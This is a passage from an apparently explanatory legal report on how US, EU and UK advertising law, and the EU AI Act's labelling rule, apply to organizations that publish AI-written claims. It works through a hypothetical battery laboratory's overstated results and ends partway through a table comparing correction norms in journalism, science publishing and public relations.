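Regulators treat AI-written claims like claims a person wrote. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an authority can stop a company from making a false claim about its product without showing that anyone meant to deceive or that a customer lost money. Advertising law is therefore easier to use against an unreviewed AI account than the law behind *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which required a loss, or US securities fraud law, which requires a guilty state of mind. But it covers only advertising, and much writing about research is not advertising.

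### The test for deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three things it must find:

- A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC does not need to produce anyone who actually fell for it.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
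- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable reader takes from the whole. A company therefore can't defend a page just by showing that each sentence is true. If the AI system had written only that the coating "reduced capacity loss by 12% at 25 °C", the statement would have been true, but a buyer might reasonably have assumed that the coating also works in a warm battery. The FTC could treat the missing 45 °C result as a deceptive omission.

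A reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC does not protect readers from every misunderstanding, though, and its statement gives the example of people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. Battery engineers would see that less capacity loss is different from longer life, but phone shoppers probably would not.

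Materiality is rarely in doubt when a publicity text makes a factual claim about a product. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and it considers information about durability and performance likely to matter. It generally ignores puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. Words such as "revolutionary" would often count as puffery, but "12% longer" would not, because readers expect a company to have measured it.

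None of the three elements concerns what the advertiser knew or intended, so a company can break the rule with a sentence that nobody there has read. Knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money for customers. Under a 1975 amendment, a court can order refunds for a deceptive practice only if a reasonable person would have known that it was dishonest or fraudulent. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main other way of getting that money. A company whose only fault was not reading its AI-written account will usually face an order to stop making the claim, though breaking that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

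### Evidence before publication

A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, a requirement called substantiation. The FTC established this rule in a 1972 case against Pfizer, which had advertised that its sunburn product would anesthetize nerves in the skin. According to the law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that a claim without a "reasonable basis" would break the law even if it was true. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule.

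The FTC (1984) later explained that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has grounds for the claim. Readers would give less weight to "12% longer" if they knew that nobody at the laboratory had checked it.

To decide how much evidence a company needs, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, how hard the evidence is to get and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. The law firm Davis+Gilbert traces these factors to the Pfizer decision. A claim of longer battery life might require months of testing, but comparing a draft with an existing report takes little work.

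Advertising law often holds accounts of research to a stricter standard because they mention tests. An advertiser that uses words such as "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the evidence it claims to have. To claim that "independent tests confirmed the result", a laboratory would need independent tests, even if its own staff had obtained good results.

The FTC expects a firm to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for its claims. An unreviewed AI claim usually fails this substantiation rule because nobody checked it against evidence before publication. The battery laboratory had a report, but the report supported a narrower claim than the one the laboratory published.

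A true sentence that nobody checked is a harder case. The laboratory would have had the evidence in its files, and it could argue that it relied on the report by giving it to the AI system, much as companies give reports to advertising agencies. This argument would be fairly strong if the laboratory had tried the system on similar reports and found almost no errors, but weak if the system often overstated its sources, as the systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested did. The question may never reach a court, because the FTC thinks bringing a case is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true.

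Later evidence does not remove the violation, however. If the laboratory answered a complaint by running new tests, and batteries with the coating did last 12% longer, it would still have lacked a reasonable basis on the day it published. The FTC may use the new results only to decide whether to bring a case, to judge whether the original evidence was adequate, or to narrow an order.

Advertising agencies have the same duty as advertisers, so an agency that drafts the page with AI can't leave all the checking to its client.

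### What a disclaimer can do

The central rule in the FTC's staff guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), is that a disclaimer can limit a claim but cannot correct a false one. If a disclaimer contradicts an important claim, the company has to change the claim.

"Our coating reduced capacity loss by 12%" is a useful claim if it includes the necessary qualification about temperature. Adding a qualification can't fix "Our coating makes batteries last 12% longer", because the laboratory never measured battery life.

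A qualification has to be clear and close to the claim, preferably in the same sentence. Readers should see it before they decide to buy, without having to search the terms of use. A company should not run an advertisement that has no room for a necessary qualification. FTC staff care less about font size than about whether the information reaches consumers.

Two older cases show that a good qualification can save a claim that would mislead readers on its own, but that fine print may not be enough. Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC held that this did not correct the headline's description of who had taken part, although it accepted fine print in the same campaign on a less important point. In the other case, a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's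 view that no added wording could keep the lender Beneficial's slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being misleading.

The notice "This page may contain errors" is a poor qualification because it is not attached to any claim, and an AI label is even less useful. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warned that "pro forma" disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.

### Worked example: "The battery lasts 500 cycles"

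Suppose the laboratory now sells a complete battery. Its engineers charged and discharged 40 cells 500 times, and only 12 still held at least 80% of their original capacity, a common threshold for the end of a battery's useful life. An AI system reads the report and writes on the product page, "The battery lasts 500 cycles."

On these results, a buyer has about a 30% chance (12 ÷ 40) of getting a battery that meets the claim. Forty cells is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18% to 45%. Even at 45%, most batteries would fail before 500 cycles.

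Without a notice, the page is very likely deceptive. The claim is express and concerns durability, and a reasonable buyer would expect the battery to work well for about 500 charges. The laboratory is also responsible for how ordinary buyers understand "lasts," even though an engineer might take it to mean that some cells can survive that long. The claim also fails the substantiation rule because the laboratory's only evidence is against it.

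If the page also said "AI-generated, may contain errors" in large type at the top, readers would see the notice but still not learn that 28 of the 40 cells fell short. The FTC would probably reach the same conclusion as before.

The laboratory might argue that a disclaimer changes what readers assume. The FTC's reasoning on substantiation starts from their assumption that a company has grounds for its claims. "May contain errors" is too weak to remove that assumption, because carefully checked publications contain errors too. "Nobody here has checked whether this page is true" would come closer. But the 500-cycle claim would still be false, and the FTC separately treats making a claim without a reasonable basis as an unfair practice. The laboratory could reply that buyers who had read the warning could have avoided the harm, but the warning would probably also put buyers off.

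A specific qualification gives the reader the missing fact, such as "In our tests, 12 of 40 cells kept at least 80% of their capacity after 500 cycles." If the laboratory puts this in a footnote and keeps "The battery lasts 500 cycles" as the headline, the page is still misleading, because the footnote contradicts the headline. The laboratory has to replace the headline with the sentence about the 12 cells. If 39 of the 40 cells had passed in tests at 25 °C, adding "at 25 °C" to the original claim would probably have been enough.

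Saying that the laboratory's cells reach "up to 500 cycles" would be a risky compromise, because only three in ten did. In 2012 the FTC settled with five window companies over claims that their windows saved "up to" a certain amount of energy. The settlements barred such claims unless all or almost all buyers were likely to save the maximum.

Finally, suppose the laboratory publishes the original page on 1 March and replaces the claim on 15 March, with the note "Until 15 March, this page said that the battery lasts 500 cycles. In our tests, only 12 of 40 cells did." The new page is accurate, but the old one probably broke the law for two weeks. The FTC says that a seller who attracts customers through deception may violate the law even if the customers learn the truth before they pay. The correction still makes an FTC case less likely, and anyone who bought a battery in early March can return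 to the page and learn what was wrong. If the laboratory had added only the general AI notice on 15 March, the false claim would still be on the page and the violation would continue.

### When can the FTC order a correction?

The FTC can also order a company to run corrective advertising to undo a false impression. The leading case concerns Listerine, a mouthwash that its makers had promoted as a help against colds and sore throats since it went on sale in 1879. In 1975 the FTC found these claims false and ordered the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, to include this sentence in future advertisements: "Contrary to prior advertising, Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or ..."

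The order applied to the next $10 million of Listerine advertising, about a year's spending, so advertising less would only postpone the duty. In print, the sentence had to be at least as large as the main text. On radio and television, no music could play while it was spoken.

In *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court upheld most of the FTC's order (Wright, 1977). The court approved a test that requires the advertisements to have played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and the belief to be likely to last after the advertisements stop. The FTC had survey evidence of both.

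The court removed "Contrary to prior advertising" from the required sentence. It thought those words would serve only to attract attention, which the type size already did, or to humiliate the company, which might have acted in good faith. The shorter sentence gives the right fact but does not tell readers that Listerine's makers had said the opposite, so it is less informative than a correction that names the error.

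Judge Robb dissented in part. He pointed out that the 1975 amendment lets courts order public notices about deceptive practices only when a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest. He found it strange that the FTC could impose a similar remedy on an honest advertiser. The majority replied that those notices are for past customers, while corrective advertising is for future ones. If so, corrective advertising may do little for people who read a false AI account and never look at the company's publicity again.

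The FTC later used the same test against Novartis, which had claimed that its Doan's pills relieved back pain better than rival painkillers. An administrative judge refused to order corrective advertising, citing a study in which beliefs created by advertising lasted no more than six months after the ads ended. The FTC overruled the judge in 1999. *D.C. Circuit upholds FTC's corrective advertising order*, in Pharmaceutical Online, quotes the FTC's comment that corrective advertising "is not a drastic remedy".

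A single AI-written page would rarely meet the test. Listerine's makers had advertised directly to consumers since 1921, while a company blog post may have a few hundred readers. The FTC would have a better case if a company had used the same false sentence throughout a long campaign, or if news sites and chatbots had repeated it so widely that buyers kept believing it.

### When is a press release an advertisement?

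The US Constitution gives commercial speech less protection than other speech, and none if it is false or misleading. The FTC's (2016) policy on advertisements that readers may mistake for other content covers only commercial speech. To identify such speech, the FTC uses factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, including whether a text refers to a specific product and its qualities, whether the speaker had an economic motive, and how the speaker published the text.

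Reynolds paid for an advertisement about a large study of heart disease, and the FTC alleged that the advertisement misrepresented the results. The company defended the text as an opinion piece on a scientific question. The FTC decided that the advertisement could still be commercial speech, so a text is not outside the FTC's authority merely because it discusses research.

Press releases can count too. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued the shoe company over its answers to critics who had accused its Asian suppliers of mistreating workers. Nike had made these statements in press releases, letters to newspapers and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, for three reasons:

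- Nike was a commercial speaker.
- It was addressing a commercial audience, including people who bought its shoes.
- It made factual statements about its own operations in order to promote sales.

The dissenting judges objected that mistakes by Nike's critics in a public debate had full constitutional protection while Nike's own did not. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue, and the parties settled. No court ruled on whether Nike's statements were false. *Kasky* interprets California's consumer laws, so it does not bind the FTC or other states. The battery post would easily meet the *Kasky* test because the laboratory sells the coating, potential buyers read its blog, and "12% longer" is a factual statement about the product.

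Scientific papers have more protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), two makers of rival drugs for premature babies' lungs fought over a journal article. One company had paid for the study, in which fewer babies died after receiving its drug. ONY, the other company, argued that the article had left out important data and sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets competitors sue over false advertising.

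A federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that researchers' conclusions cannot be the basis of a false-advertising claim if the researchers describe their data and methods accurately, the data are not fraudulent and scientists genuinely disagree about the subject. The court thought other scientists were better placed than judges to settle such questions. ONY had also objected to a press release and other promotion of the article, but the court protected extracts from such an article as long as they did not mislead readers about its conclusions.

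An AI summary that overgeneralizes can lose this protection. If a company's paper reported fewer deaths in one group of hospitals and the AI-written release said "our drug saves more babies", the release would not be a fair extract. The company could not defend it by pointing to the scientific debate, because the objection would be that the release misdescribes the paper. It is less certain how far a release has to depart from a paper before it misleads readers about the paper's conclusions.

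Other companies' AI-written accounts are harder to classify. OpenAI sells AI models, and potential customers read its disputed claim that ten mathematical problems had gone a decade without progress. The three reasons in *Kasky* would probably apply to that claim, but the FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices. Bloomberg's summaries were part of its news service, which has full constitutional protection. Elsevier's Q&A described an author's research rather than the journal's merits, so advertising law would probably not have helped Madison Williams-Hoffman.

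Even a plainly commercial text may come from an organization outside the FTC's authority. The FTC Act applies to corporations that do business for their own profit or that of their members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to proceed against a nonprofit association because it gave substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in private practice. Most private universities are nonprofits without such members. Public universities are part of state government, which raises further doubts about the FTC's authority over them.

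This leaves out many university press releases, though studies of exaggeration in science publicity have often focused on them. State consumer laws may still apply to some of these releases. If a university licensed the battery coating to a manufacturer, the FTC could pursue the manufacturer for repeating "12% longer" on its product page, but probably not the university for publishing the claim first.

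### FTC policy on AI in 2025 and 2026

The FTC's best-known AI cases from this period concern companies' claims about AI tools. None concerned a false AI-written claim about the publisher's own products, but they still give some idea of how the FTC would treat such a claim.

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of overstating the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. National Law Review reports that the company advertised 98% accuracy, while independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content. A director at the FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss". According to the complaint, the developers had trained the model to classify academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool for all kinds of text. The error resembles the battery laboratory's, since both companies applied a claim to conditions in which no one had tested it.

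The final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado from advertising how accurate or effective its detection products are unless it has what the FTC describes as "competent and reliable evidence". The order applies the 1972 substantiation rule to an AI product. The rule would apply equally if Workado had asked a chatbot to write the advertisement.

The FTC's case against Rytr is closer to the subject because Rytr sold an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC complained that the tool could produce detailed customer reviews without regard to their accuracy, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 a commission with new members voted 2–0 to cancel the agreement. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners explained that the original complaint had not described any violation. They listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for helping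 others to deceive:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use its product to break the law.

The commissioners found no evidence of any of these. On the first, they noted that the complaint accused Rytr only of supplying a tool that customers might have used to make deceptive material. They therefore treated the customer as the maker of the text, even though Rytr's software would have generated the words. A company that publishes a false AI account should expect to be treated as its maker too. The commissioners added in the order that the FTC will hold people accountable when they "use AI to violate the law".

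The order was also political. The FTC cancelled the agreement after a review required by President Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the burden on AI innovation as one reason. A later commission could be stricter with toolmakers. The rules on the advertiser's own responsibility are much older and have stayed in place through many changes of government.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is about companies that market AI systems. Its main target is developers who secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC attributes AI hallucinations, or invented content, to technical and resource limits, and believes that they do not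 by themselves raise concerns about deception. This view is not a defence for organizations that publish false AI-written claims, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

A developer may therefore face no trouble with the FTC if its chatbot invents a battery life in a private conversation. But if the laboratory copies the invented figure onto its product page, the laboratory is making its own advertising claim. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work largely dealt with deceptive claims about what AI can do. It is uncertain how strictly the FTC would treat an honest company that had published a false AI account.

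### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers what businesses tell consumers. A statement is misleading if it is likely to change a decision, such as whether to buy, and is either false or presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if it is literally correct. This is close to the FTC's test. The Hamm court applied Germany's version of these rules when it ruled against the clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles.

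The EU's highest court has held that a business can breach the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive through an honest mistake. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through the agency on certain dates. The hotels had promised this, then broken the promise. The court held that the statement could be misleading however careful the agency had been. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court applied the directive even though the mistake was unintentional and affected only one customer, who could arguably have found the right date himself.

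A battery laboratory that had checked its AI account and missed an error could therefore still break EU law, and one that had checked nothing would have even less excuse. New EU rules due to apply from 27 September 2026 also add false claims about how long a product lasts in normal use to the list of practices that are always unfair. Under those rules, a regulator would not have to show that a false claim such as "lasts 500 cycles" had influenced anyone's decision.

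In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the earlier rules on unfair practices in April 2025. The test for a misleading statement changed little, but the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies without going to court. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, enforces a separate code. It cannot impose fines, but it can have advertisements withdrawn and publicize its rulings.

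| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the company have evidence? | Before publication | When a court or authority asks for it | Before publication, under the industry code |
| Must the company have meant to mislead? | No | No | No, for fines and orders |
| What can a first violation cost? | Usually an order to stop | Varies by country; in some cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected | A fine of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

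The directive and the UK act mainly protect consumers, so separate rules would govern a page selling the coating to battery manufacturers. The UK industry code also covers advertising to businesses but excludes press releases, so it would not apply if the laboratory emailed its AI-written release to journalists. It would probably apply if the laboratory put the same text on its own website to sell the coating, and the laboratory would then need evidence for "12% longer" before publishing the page.

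## When must an organization disclose that a text was written by AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required an organization to label an AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The organization can omit the label if someone has properly reviewed the text and a person or body holds editorial responsibility for it. Unlike advertising law, the rule applies whether or not the text is true. China and South Korea also have labelling laws that cover text, while New York and California have no general rule of this kind.

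### Which texts the EU rule covers

Article 50(4) applies to text that an AI system has generated or altered and that an organization has "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". That phrase contains three conditions, and a text has to meet all of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define each one:

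- **Published.** A fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people can read the text, whether or not they pay. A subscription newsletter counts. Internal company communications, professional correspondence and messages to a small closed group do not.
- **Informing the public.** The text is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Very short texts that convey little of any of these fall outside the rule.
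- **Matters of public interest.** The subject is relevant to society, locally or more widely, and merits public debate or scrutiny.

The Commission's list of such matters includes politics, public services, justice, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. This last category could cover almost any research finding. The Commission adds that what counts can change over time, so a company can't always be sure whether a regulator will later count a post's topic as one of these matters.

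The rule can also cover a text that a person wrote and an AI system then altered. The Commission's examples include a lifestyle article about diets and disease that AI has partly changed, and an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision. Bloomberg puts similar summaries above its own stories. The rule does not apply when a chatbot shows a news summary only to the person who asked for it, because nobody has published the summary.

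### Who has to add the label?

The duty falls on the deployer, which in the battery case is the laboratory. The employee who wrote the prompt is not a separate deployer, because he acted under the laboratory's instructions. The provider of the AI system has a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks, but publishers got no extension for the visible label.

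An organization may be able to avoid the duty to disclose by outsourcing its writing. According to the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. If the same reasoning applies to press releases, a laboratory could hire a public relations agency, ask nothing about AI and have no duty to label the release, even though the laboratory's name is on it. The agency would have the duty, and its staff may know nothing about the laboratory's research. The German court in Hamm was stricter about false advertising, holding a clinic responsible for its contractor's chatbot.

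A newswire or web host that only passes on other people's text is not a deployer either, although the Commission encourages such companies to keep any labels in place.

Organizations outside the EU have to comply if they foresee that people there will read the text. The Commission gives the example of posting deep fakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) on the globally accessible internet. A Californian company's English-language blog is probably covered too. The rule does not bind a foreign organization whose text reaches the EU through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

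### What counts as review?

To use the exemption, an organization needs both a review and someone with editorial responsibility.

The review can be either human review or editorial control. In human review, one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. In editorial control, an editor-in-chief or similar authority can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that power in practice. The Commission includes fact-checking here too.

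Several common practices fall short:

- checking spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without applying it to the text
- having another AI system review the text
- approving the text after a quick look

Under these standards, the legal test is whether a text was reviewed, regardless of whether it was edited. An automated check like the one Zyskind tested could help the laboratory's lead chemist find errors, but it could not replace her.

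It is less clear how thorough her review has to be. Suppose she confirms only that the 12%, the 40 cells and the 300 cycles all appear in the report. The text would still contain "12% longer" and omit the 45 °C result. She could argue that she had met the minimum, but a regulator could reply that she had checked the figures without examining the substance. The wording of the guidelines favours the regulator's position.

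Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including its review. An individual, an editorial board or the company itself can hold it. The concept comes from EU media law, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret it consistently with that law while also applying it to organizations that are not media companies.

The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find, and the Commission accepts listing them in a website's terms and conditions. The laboratory could therefore meet this condition by naming itself in its legal notice, and readers would know where to complain. But the employee and the communications office could not have learned from the notice which of them was supposed to read the draft.

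### AI changes after approval

If an AI system makes a substantive change after the review, the organization loses the exemption, because the reviewer approved a different text. For example, the chemist might approve a post that mentions the 45 °C result. The communications office then asks an AI system to cut the post to 200 words for a newsletter. The AI system removes the sentence about 45 °C, and the office publishes the shorter version before anyone with relevant knowledge has seen it.

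Correcting a comma should not matter, because the Commission refers to "substantive" intervention. A second review of the short version would presumably restore the exemption, although the guidelines don't address this directly.

The Commission's examples of exempt texts include an AI-supported translation, if a person has reviewed the translation itself. To be exempt, a laboratory that publishes its post in six languages would need someone to check each AI translation. Someone would also need to check each version that a tool such as PR Newswire's Amplify makes from an approved release.

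### Six texts put through the test

The table shows how the rule would treat six common kinds of AI-written text. Some entries are based on the Commission's own examples, and the others are inferences.

| Text | Label needed if nobody has reviewed it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company's investor report | Yes | The Commission gives this example |
| Research centre's blog post | Usually | The Commission lists an academic blog with internal peer review as exempt |
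| Product page | No | The Commission excludes ordinary product descriptions |
| Product page with a health claim | Probably | The exclusion does not extend to health claims |
| Press release on a scientific result | Usually | Scientific developments can be matters of public interest |
| Internal memo | No | The organization has not published it |

None of the six would need a label if it had a proper review and a holder of editorial responsibility. The Commission gives the example of a listed company's AI-written sustainability report that professionals in a relevant function, such as compliance, have reviewed.

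The European Commission excludes advertisements and product descriptions from the labelling requirement unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. "Our coating makes batteries last 12% longer" might therefore need no label on a laboratory's product page. If the laboratory added "so fewer batteries go to landfill", it would be making a sustainability claim and would probably need one. Battery life is arguably a sustainability matter in itself, since the EU's new rules on durability claims come from a directive about the green transition.

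A product page that needs no label still has to comply with advertising law.

Whether a press release concerns a matter of public interest depends largely on the result it announces. A release about a drug trial clearly does, because it concerns public health. One about a coating for electric-car batteries concerns a scientific development and perhaps the environment. A laboratory might have a better argument that a release about a slightly thinner version of an existing coating is not of public interest. But it would have trouble making that argument if it had paid a newswire to bring the news to the public.

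Whether a release counts as published also depends on how the laboratory sends it out. Emailing it to five journalists is probably professional correspondence, but putting it on a newswire is publication.

### Why a label added later comes too late

Under Article 50(5), readers must be told clearly that a text is AI-written, no later than their first exposure to it. The Commission applies this to each reader separately. Suppose the laboratory publishes an unreviewed post about its coating on Monday and adds an AI label on Wednesday. If 900 people read the post before the label was added and another 300 first read it afterward, the laboratory complied only for the 300. Some of the 900 may return and see the label, but this doesn't meet the requirement because it is no longer their first exposure.

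A label added later therefore can't undo the breach, but it prevents it from continuing. Authorities consider duration when they set a fine, so the laboratory still has a reason to add the label on Wednesday.

The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, suggests placing the AI label above the text, near the headline or in a publication notice at the beginning. Readers would see a label at the end only after they had finished the text. The Commission also rejects labels that people can easily miss, such as those in terms of use or under several layers of menus.

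If other companies distribute the text, the deployer should take proportionate steps to make sure their readers also see the label. The laboratory could require this in its contract with the newswire.

Texts that an organization published before 2 August 2026 need no label. The thousands of fully AI-generated press releases that Pangram counted up to June can therefore stay as they are. A text that an AI system wrote in July needs a label if the organization published it without review on or after 2 August.

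### What the rule leaves open

An organization can comply with Article 50 while publishing a false statement, as long as it labels the text as AI-written. The battery laboratory would have met its disclosure duty by putting a clear AI label above its unreviewed post, even while telling readers that batteries last 12% longer. The AI label on Elsevier's faulty Q&A would probably also have satisfied Article 50 if Elsevier had published the Q&A after August 2026.

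The false statement may still break other laws, including the rules on misleading advertising. Organizations that sign the code of practice acknowledge that a label does not exempt them from these laws, and that disclosure is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

Conversely, the exemption lets a reviewed text go unlabelled even if it is wrong. If the chemist examined the draft carefully but missed the 45 °C result, the laboratory could publish it without a label, and Article 50 would not require a correction. The code calls for signatories to act without undue delay on well-founded complaints about missing or incorrect labels, but this would not cover a reader's complaint that the 12% claim was false.

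One argument for the exemption is that it encourages organizations to check AI-written text. An organization that dislikes AI labels can avoid them by paying someone to compare each draft with its source. But it could also label every text without reading any of them, which is cheaper. Its choice will depend partly on how readers react to the labels.

An organization could also claim to have reviewed texts that nobody read. This would be hard to disprove, because the code does not require signatories to document the review of each text.

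Readers can't tell much from a missing AI label. A person may have written the text, an expert may have approved text written by AI, the rule may not cover its subject, or the publisher may have broken the law.

One could object that an AI-written text is still AI-written after review, and that the purpose of Article 50 is to tell people about AI. The exemption does let publishers withhold that information. However, AI is now used in so much professional writing that readers would soon learn very little from a label on every text it touched. But if the aim is to warn readers about unchecked text, a better label would be "Nobody has reviewed this text." An AI label is an unreliable sign that a text is unchecked, since a careful publisher may choose to label reviewed texts as well.

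### How binding are the guidelines and the code?

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A court could decide that the exemption requires more or less checking than the Commission believes.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission would formally adopt them when all the translations were ready, and they would apply only from then. Article 50 took effect on 2 August regardless. The guidelines' web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now has translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The Commission last updated the page on 5 November, so formal adoption had probably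 happened by then.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which came out on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the AI Act, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

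Media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exemption must have a policy for reviewing texts before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures that make review possible.

The code confusingly defines the texts that need labels as those without human review or editorial control "and" without anyone holding editorial responsibility. Read literally, this leaves out a text that nobody has read if a company accepts responsibility for it. Companies are usually responsible for what is on their own websites, so hardly any corporate text would then need a label. The Act exempts a text only if someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so an unread text needs a label even if the company accepts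 responsibility. The Act prevails because a voluntary code cannot narrow a legal duty.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 219 of which had signed the section for deployers, including Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed only the section for providers, which covers machine-readable marks. All five publish accounts of their own research and products, and Article 50(4) applies to them as publishers whether or not they sign the section for deployers.

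Organizations that have not signed the code must show compliance in another way. The Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the code's and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and may treat doing so as a reason to reduce a fine.

### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a laboratory with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. When setting a fine, authorities consider how serious the breach was, whether it was negligent or intentional,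 and how far the organization cooperated.

National authorities enforce the labelling rule for most organizations. The Commission's AI Office enforces it when a company publishes text written by its own AI system, built on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI used ChatGPT to write an announcement about its research, the AI Office would supervise the labelling, while a national authority would supervise the battery laboratory. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

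Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach has a right to complain, but some countries at first had nobody to receive complaints. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report from 6 August, Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The AI Office's online complaint tool is for reports about providers the office supervises, so it would not have helped a Danish reader with a complaint about a battery company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on member states naming authorities and giving them enough resources.

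No authority appears to have announced a fine for an unlabelled text in the rule's first four months. This is weak evidence about compliance, since investigations take time and an unlabelled AI text is hard to recognize. Even if a detector correctly identified a text as AI-written, the authority would still have to find out whether anyone had reviewed it.

### Rules in China, South Korea, New York and California

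China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are broader than the EU rule. Companies that offer AI services have to put visible labels on some kinds of generated text and hidden marks in file metadata. People and organizations that post AI-generated content on online platforms have to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. This duty is not limited to matters of public interest, and it has no exemption for text that a human has reviewed. If the battery laboratory posted its AI-written account on a Chinese social network, it would have to declare the AI's role even if the chemist had approved every word.

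South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI products or services to tell users about the AI and label its output. A company that uses such a service to write a blog post is generally a user under the act and has no duty to label the post. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

New York's main AI disclosure law for publicity covers advertisements with "synthetic performers", meaning AI-made figures that look like real people, and does not apply to written claims. It was due to take effect in June 2026. The NY FAIR News Act, a bill state lawmakers introduced in early 2026, would require news organizations to label content made largely by generative AI and have a person review it before publication. It would not apply to a company describing its own products.

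California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from large AI providers, but not text. Lawmakers postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU rule took effect. A separate California rule, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. They must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. As in the EU, review removes the duty, but in California the reviewer must be a licensed health professional.

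## What do journalism, science publishing and public relations require after an error?

Press regulators and scientific bodies expect a public notice that identifies the error. Public relations bodies expect their members to correct false statements promptly, but let members choose the wording and placement. The table compares the code that most British newspapers follow, widely used guidelines for scientific journals, and the codes of the main public relations bodies in the United States and Britain.

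| | British press | Scientific journals | Public relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the error? | The editor and publisher | The authors for the paper, the editor for the notice | The practitioner responsible for the statement |
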